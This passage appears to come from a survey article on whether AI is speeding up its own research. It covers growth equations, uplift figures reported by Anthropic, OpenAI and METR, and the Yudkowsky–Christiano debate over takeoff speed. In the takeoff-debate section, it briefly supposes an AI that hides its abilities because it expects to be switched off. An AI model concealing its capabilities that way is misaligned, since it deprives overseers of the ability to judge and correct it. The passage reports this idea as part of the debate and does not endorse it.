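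The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks because it relies on the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours to convert task length to automated work. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to every task over an hour, the estimated return falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

The model also leaves out compute for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Including it would make an acceleration harder to achieve. On the other hand, the model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, which could understate what such an AI would add. Nobody has good data on which tasks will still need people, but Chan and colleagues mention a separate analysis by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research quickly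 enough could set off an explosion despite those tasks.

### Long training runs

Jones's equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. If the number of researchers became infinite, progress would immediately become infinite too. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden burst of research can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

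Training runs are usually the longest wait in the loop. Better algorithms can shorten them, as Forethought emphasises, but any efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to train a better model. If efficiency triples, a company can train an equally able model in one month instead of three, or a better model in the same three months.

Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead improve the same model repeatedly with shorter rounds of later training. How far this can go is unknown, and they say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes would delay the loop. Growth can still be very fast when each round takes a fixed three months, so the waiting time matters most in scenarios that take days or weeks.

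### Growth spurts and narrow abilities

The bottlenecks may take effect at different times, which could produce a growth spurt. The spurt might end because the part AI has improved becomes too small a share of the total to matter, as in the earlier example of training split equally between two parts, or because that part has little room for improvement. For example, if the code that performs calculations on a chip already uses 50 per cent of the chip's computing capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

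Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster. New network designs are harder to check, but the Transformer suggests they can matter far more. One METR experiment supports the idea of a spurt. In it, AI agents worked on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human programmers spent about 2,500 dollars on each further 1 per cent. The agents did only one run, and a more able model might find improvements they missed. Each new generation of models could then bring its own spurt, and it would be hard to tell a quick series of spurts from a lasting acceleration.

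How long spurts could continue depends on how much better software can get. Davidson and Houlden assume that after full automation, software efficiency could rise by a factor of between one million and ten quadrillion (10^16) before reaching its limits, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. The wide range reflects how little is known about those limits.

An acceleration could also last a long time but stay within narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Broad abilities accelerate too only if enough of each gain in efficiency carries over to them, and Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this to their condition. Suppose the total for the narrow loop is 1.2, which is above the threshold, but the share that carries over shrinks by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The combined total is then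 0.9, which is below the threshold. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad abilities are improving at half their original rate.

This imbalance might not last. While improving its own test scores, a narrow system could discover a method that lets AI learn from very few examples while in use, and its successors could then also learn skills that are hard to score.

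## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The loop gain depends on how much more research gets done with AI than without it. Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have published many figures that seem to measure this, ranging from no effect to a twelvefold gain. The figures differ mainly because they describe four different things: the share of code that AI writes, how much more productive AI makes one person, the speed of the whole research process, and whether any acceleration would sustain itself.

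In a hypothetical example, an AI writes 80 per cent of an engineer's code. Coding used to take half her week, but the AI writes the easier lines, which took only 60 per cent of her coding time. This saves her 30 per cent of the week, but she spends 10 per cent of the week checking the AI's work. She now does a week's work in four-fifths of a week, an uplift of 1.25. Her company's research also needs experiments, which use as many chips as before. If staff account for a third of research effort, giving everyone this uplift raises effort by about 8 per cent. Progress then continues at a slightly higher speed, unless it produces models that raise the uplift again. If the AI wrote harder lines, the same 80 per cent could mean a much larger gain.

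### Code, and the people who direct it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the best-known figures. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80 per cent figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, the tracing has gaps, and some of the other lines come from automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90 per cent or more, but those figures also include scripts and experimental code.

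The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. The extra code has also created extra work, and human review has become a bottleneck.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks the eightfold figure is still some evidence about researchers' uplift. If work other than coding took half of an engineer's time and set a rigid limit, even instant coding would only double her output, including her code. If code output rises eightfold, the other work can't be such a rigid limit, provided that the extra code is useful. One reply to Kwa describes a company that tests more product ideas now that code is easier to produce, but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents the argument as his own opinion and notes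 that others at METR disagree.

In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would greatly exaggerate the speedup.

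### Why self-reports run high

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

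That trial tested the tools of early 2025 on people who already knew their code thoroughly, so its result doesn't show how much the tools of late 2026 speed up work. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools and in February 2026 reported that returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both margins of error included zero. The results probably understated the gain, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

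Surveys avoid that difficulty but again rely on self-assessment. In a METR survey from May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold.

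The reported gains have still kept growing. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR in autumn 2026 that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, so it is weaker evidence than the March poll. But bias should affect both answers similarly, so it is hard to attribute the doubling entirely to bias.

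### Research tasks that AI does by itself

Uplift figures combine the AI's work with the person's, so another way to judge AI's contribution is to give it a research task to do alone. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so a 52-fold speedup on this test doesn't imply a similar one for a real training run. The test is better for comparing models with one another and with people.

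In working systems, the gains have been much smaller. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It made one step in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. Because Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, this was a complete but very weak feedback loop.

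The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a program that rewrites itself. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps the versions that work as starting points for further edits. After 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software bugs had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent improved less when the part that makes the edits was kept fixed, so it gained something from getting better at changing itself. But the language model inside it never changed, so the agent could improve only its tools and its way of working. Ord expects gains of this kind to run out soon.

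Anthropic's agents have also worked on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared results. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

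Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Favaro and Clark describe an experiment in which Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

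Agents also do worse once people have found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT experiment described earlier, from METR's *Expenditure horizon* (Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Programmers had long competed to improve that code, whereas Anthropic's test starts from code with plenty of waste left in it. This probably explains much of the difference between the plateau in METR's experiment and the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test.

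Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) tested whether agents can produce a finished piece of research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, but the failure fits the other evidence, because the agents could carry out the work but fell short on quality.

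### How often people still step in

OpenAI announced in its September 2026 report *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, a person still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

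Ramez Naam notes in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models finished only 86 per cent without human help. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80 per cent success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's standard tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about three hours, 12 times as long. Naam concludes that real AI research is much harder than the tests suggest.

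Naam admits that the comparison isn't like for like. A researcher's request may be vaguer than a METR task, and a researcher may step in to save time even when the AI would have succeeded. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, the figures don't point to a system that could run a research programme for weeks, as it would have to without people.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published the same month, measures how large a part Claude plays in the company's research and development, so it can rise quickly even if the work goes no faster. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to grade the work. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks, and that the index shows no task Claude completed entirely on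 its own.

### The speed of the whole process

One direct measure of research speed is how quickly successive models improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

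METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and cites about 1.7 times from the system card of a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

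The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed Anthropic's test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

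That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate might also overstate real progress, because most of the tests have clear right answers, and automatic scoring makes the skills they test easier to train.

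Estimates of recent progress also depend on which index is used. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 37 tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, which METR used. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, compares the two for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates for Epoch's index put it on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks in which an AI takes many steps alone, and that high-level mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If so, both indexes could be right, and Anthropic's would be the better guide to the feedback loop, since coding matters more than mathematics for building the next model.

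METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of it. On the central estimate, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the added 0.9. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from people using it as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

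Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Two facts count in METR's favour: it had full independence in reaching its conclusions, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

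A twelvefold increase in researchers' output and a twofold increase in the pace of AI progress can both be roughly right. If staff account for a third of research effort, getting 12 times as much work from them raises total effort about 2.3-fold. Test scores also rise because training runs get bigger, and AI assistance doesn't speed up that growth. Researchers at a company could therefore feel that AI has transformed their work while the company's models improve less than twice as fast.

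### Calibrating the loop

A faster pace of research isn't necessarily self-sustaining. Anthropic's compute and staff both grew during the period METR studied, and the definition concerns what would happen if they stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with a calibration, which means putting the best available numbers into their growth condition. They multiply three quantities to get the loop gain.

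The return to research is again 1, with algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling every year. To estimate how efficiency affects ability, they use Epoch's data on many models, in which each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points. The formula uses 2.7-fold increases, each of which corresponds to 6.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, so one more ECI point takes an efficiency gain of about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

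Almost no data exist on how much extra research effort each ECI point brings, so they work out how much the loop would need to sustain itself. With a return of 1, it takes 15 per cent more research effort to raise efficiency by 15 per cent, so a model that is one point better must get at least 15 per cent more research done. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. For the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

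Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. They treat the uplift at that time as zero, since METR's trial had found no gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the time it came out Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, which is below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so 9 per cent is more of an upper limit than a best guess. The staff poll also asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the score are for different models.

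The table applies the same method to other figures. The percentages assume continuous compounding, as in the formula.

| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Basis | Rise per point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Low end of METR's May 2026 survey | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| 1.6-fold | Anthropic's fourfold uplift, if staff are a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| 2-fold | High end of METR's survey | 4.3% | 0.28 |
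| 4-fold | Anthropic's poll at face value | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold | What the threshold requires | 15.4% | 1 |

The second row is more realistic than the fourth because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, people's work is only part of what research needs. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, so the fourfold uplift would be enough. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent a point. Effort may well be growing faster now, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

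Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate how much research effort rises per ECI point without asking people how productive they feel. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI reflects how much the AI's work contributes. Older estimates imply that improving a model by one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. Multiplying that percentage by the budget share gives the rise in research effort per point. For that rise to reach 15 per cent, running AI would have to take about half of the research budget at the high estimate, and slightly more than all of it at the low one. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

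In a METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Would the loop have to be five times stronger?

Naam reaches a similar conclusion with more confidence. He estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same product as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate implies a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2, which matches the top two rows of the table. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. He also expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts that this would become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

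Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the rest of Naam's case, including diminishing returns to research and the absence of any acceleration so far. Naam made the point about acceleration in September, before METR published its evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. The argument about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks persistence helps in both fields because there are many easy finds to work through, though the NanoGPT agents ran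 out of those quickly.

Naam's estimate and the table both describe averages over a long period, so the loop could be stronger now. If the latest self-reports are accurate, research staff went from about 6 times their normal output with Mythos 5 to about 12 times with Anthropic's newest internal model. On the calibration's assumptions, a doubling of total research effort would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 ECI points higher than Mythos 5. If staff account for only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about 1.5 points.

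## Takeoff speed and how it is forecast

Crossing the threshold would start a takeoff but wouldn't determine its length. Going from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it could take ten days or ten years. Forecasters also disagree about what marks the start and end of a takeoff, and whether to measure it by AI's abilities or by changes in the economy. Two people who both predict a "fast takeoff" may therefore expect quite different events.

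### What the clock measures

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, his scale defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The two-year foom that Yudkowsky allowed for in 2008 would be moderate on this scale.

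The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by just under 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year.

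A takeoff can count as "slow" under this test and still be an explosion by most people's standards. If output followed the hyperbola from the first table, it would triple in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the equation would reach infinity two years after that doubling began. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes a similar point with a simple economy in which AI's output triples every year and is added to people's output, which the table holds at 1.

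| Year | AI's output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and it would more than double if people's output also grew at its ordinary rate, so this takeoff is slow. But at the end of year 2 the economy is growing no faster than China's did for decades, and over the next three years it nearly quadruples. If AI's output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

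Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The medieval case that came closest was the doubling in the 300 years after 1300. It narrowly fails to qualify because, although output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, it had in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. The case is also a poor guide to a takeoff because it was a recovery from a fall in output between 1100 and 1300.

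In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, Tom Davidson measured takeoff speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching and could switch within a year if they made it a priority. He admits that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could meet a 5 per cent threshold, and AI might already have transformed the world by the time it reached 50 per cent. AI at the 20 per cent mark could add roughly 10 trillion dollars a year to world output.

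Davidson's measure of takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent in three years and reaches superintelligence six months later, while most businesses are still deciding whether to use it. Davidson would call that a three-year takeoff, and Bostrom would call it moderate. By Christiano's test it would be fast, because the economy would not have gone through a four-year doubling first.

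### Fast and sudden are different things

A takeoff is discontinuous if AI jumps to a much higher level of ability without passing through the levels between. A continuous takeoff can still finish within a year. Davidson's model assumes that abilities rise smoothly with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Suppose an AI that can do every cognitive task needs only ten times the effective compute of one that can do 20 per cent. A company that had used a small share of its chips to train the weaker AI could close that gap within ten months by using five times as many chips for the next models and doubling its algorithmic efficiency. Models trained along the way would manage 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the tasks.

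In Davidson's simulations, one takeoff in ten lasts 0.8 years or less, and none of them contains a jump. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such fast but continuous progress to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous but terrifying slope. Alexander had earlier called Davidson's scenario a "slow takeoff" but retracted the label. A takeoff with a jump could also be long if, for example, a new algorithm took AI from 20 to 60 per cent of tasks overnight and the remaining 40 per cent took ten years.

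### Would there be a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff speeds in late 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out both sides. Christiano argues that anyone who can build a world-changing machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the earlier one would still be impressive. Ships, computers and chess programs all improved along fairly smooth curves. He likewise expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to arrive before AI that is great at it. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

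Yudkowsky answers that progress can be smooth on a graph and abrupt in its effects. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Yudkowsky's examples include the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first that could fly at all. For self-improvement he returns to the nuclear pile, where piles with multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly identical but behave very differently.

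Yudkowsky's main evidence for a fast takeoff is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Alexander writes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes that would have made them much better at both went unused. He argues that AI companies look for useful improvements all the time and would pick up such gains as they appeared. Yudkowsky answers that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were also good enough for nuclear physics, so at least one modest change in design can make a brain capable in many fields at once.

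Christiano's reply is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to measure than for those that companies test and sell, where someone will notice an easy improvement. Alexander points out that a jump in self-improvement requires a gap between AI that helps researchers a little and AI that replaces them. Research groups in which interns do much of the work and a professor solves the hardest problems suggest that there are levels in between. Anthropic's research in 2026 appears to be at one of those levels, faster with AI but still dependent on people, as one would expect if Christiano is right.

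The two men also disagree about what will happen before the takeoff. Christiano expects several years in which AI visibly changes the economy, drives cars, attracts enormous investment and alarms governments. Yudkowsky thinks growth could stay close to normal until the end. Regulators can delay self-driving cars for years, but an AI that endangers humanity doesn't need their approval. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also hide its abilities. An ordinary-looking economy is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his scenario includes one until it is too late to respond.

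They did differ on investment. Christiano thought hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars would flow into AI, leaving few neglected gains for a sudden breakthrough to exploit. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that this would happen. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are now investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, which favours Christiano's view.

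A bet they made in 2022 went the other way. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. If the bet is a fair test, someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. But Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* warns that neither had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. The medal therefore depended partly on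 which problems the organisers happened to choose.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Most quantitative forecasts now start from growth equations, and Davidson's 2023 model was an early and influential example. It estimates how quickly AI developers will increase effective compute by enough to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take a 10,000-fold increase, but he thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

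Developers can raise effective compute by improving algorithms, buying better chips or spending more on the largest training run. Davidson estimated that without help from AI, they would raise it about tenfold every two years, so four tenfold steps would take eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks raised the estimate to about 12 years, and assuming that AI automates a growing share of research and the wider economy lowered it to about five.

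He then drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, and the median takeoff fell to about three years. Some of the longest distances disappeared, because the distance can't be greater than the total increase needed to build human-level AI. Some draws also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so that AI was already doing much of the research when the measured takeoff began. A tenth of the takeoffs lasted more than 12.5 years.

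Davidson's own estimate kept the median of three years but widened the range. He gave a 10 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than about four months, because the model excludes jumps, and a 10 per cent chance that it would last more than 20 years, because training and using advanced AI could be delayed. He expected the next step, from AI that matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks to AI that far surpasses them, to take less than a year. Algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

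Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, which is more recent than that last figure, though the two may not count the same improvements. The model also leaves out data, which matters more now that developers train models on problems that a program can grade. Its median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, which looks late compared with the 2026 forecasts.

### Forecasts that start from full automation

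Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company, and estimates how much progress could then come from software alone. Its four main inputs are how much the automated researchers speed up software progress at first, the return to research r, how far software is from its limits, and how much researchers get in each other's way when many work at once. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 per cent probability that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. They define a year of progress by the recent rate from chips and software together, so software has to make up for the missing progress from chips.

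Davidson and Houlden's ten-year figure depends heavily on the assumed limits, which they put 6 to 16 years of progress away. If the true limit is less than ten years of progress away, no amount of research can produce the larger explosion. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. They also quote Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who suggests that a millionfold gain in software might take a company from 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million superintelligent ones that think 120 times as fast.

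Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation. They assume that AI does all the research, that r stays at its estimated level and that nothing else limits progress. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency, A, is then proportional to A^0.39, so it rises 1.31-fold with each doubling of A, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Growth is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, when progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The first nine doublings take 17 months in total.

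The calculation is easy to check but fragile. The same equation puts all the later doublings, infinitely many of them, within less than two further months, so the model must be close to breaking down by then. From the third doubling on, each takes less time than a three-month training run. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones expected less than twice as fast.

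The last point matters because the timing depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio. Halving both leaves r at about 1.4, but progress then takes about 2.7 years to reach the tenfold pace, after a 130,000-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 360-fold one. If a shortage of chips for experiments pushes r below 1, progress never reaches that pace. On the other hand, the calculation may overstate the time, because it starts from today's pace and so leaves out the initial jump that Davidson and Houlden expect when AI systems take over the research.

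The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, instead wrote a scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI assistants make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026, and an AI codes better than any human by spring 2027. By September 2027, an AI far better than any person at AI research makes that research about 50 times as fast, and a shortage of compute prevents a larger gain. The group described everything after 2026 as quite speculative. Progress has so far kept up with the scenario's first step. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is larger than the scenario's 1.5-fold, though it covers progress from all sources, not only algorithms.

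### What panels of forecasters expect

Other forecasts come from asking people. After the 2021 debate, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 69 per cent chance that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first, about four points lower than before. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7. These answers reflect how persuasive the debate was at least as much as how takeoffs work.

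METR's 2025 pilot study asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, a more precise question. They gave AI progress an 8 to 20 per cent chance of running at three times its normal pace by 2029. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a very similar event is higher, at 60 per cent, but it assumes that AI has already taken over the research. A forecaster who accepted that estimate and thought there was a 30 per cent chance of AI taking over the research in time would put the overall chance at 18 per cent. Much of the gap between the modellers and the panels could therefore come from disagreement about when full automation will arrive.

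The panel's range now looks somewhat low. By METR's 2026 estimate, Anthropic would need to speed up by a further factor of about 1.6 to reach a tripled pace, and it has more than two years to do so. But the estimate covers only one company, so it doesn't show that the field is on course for that pace.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

None of the three definitions of takeoff gives a clear measure of its speed yet. World output shows no sign of doubling in four years. Takeoff may or may not have started by Davidson's definition, because nobody has measured what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate. It has not started by Bostrom's, because people still choose the research and correct the AI's mistakes.

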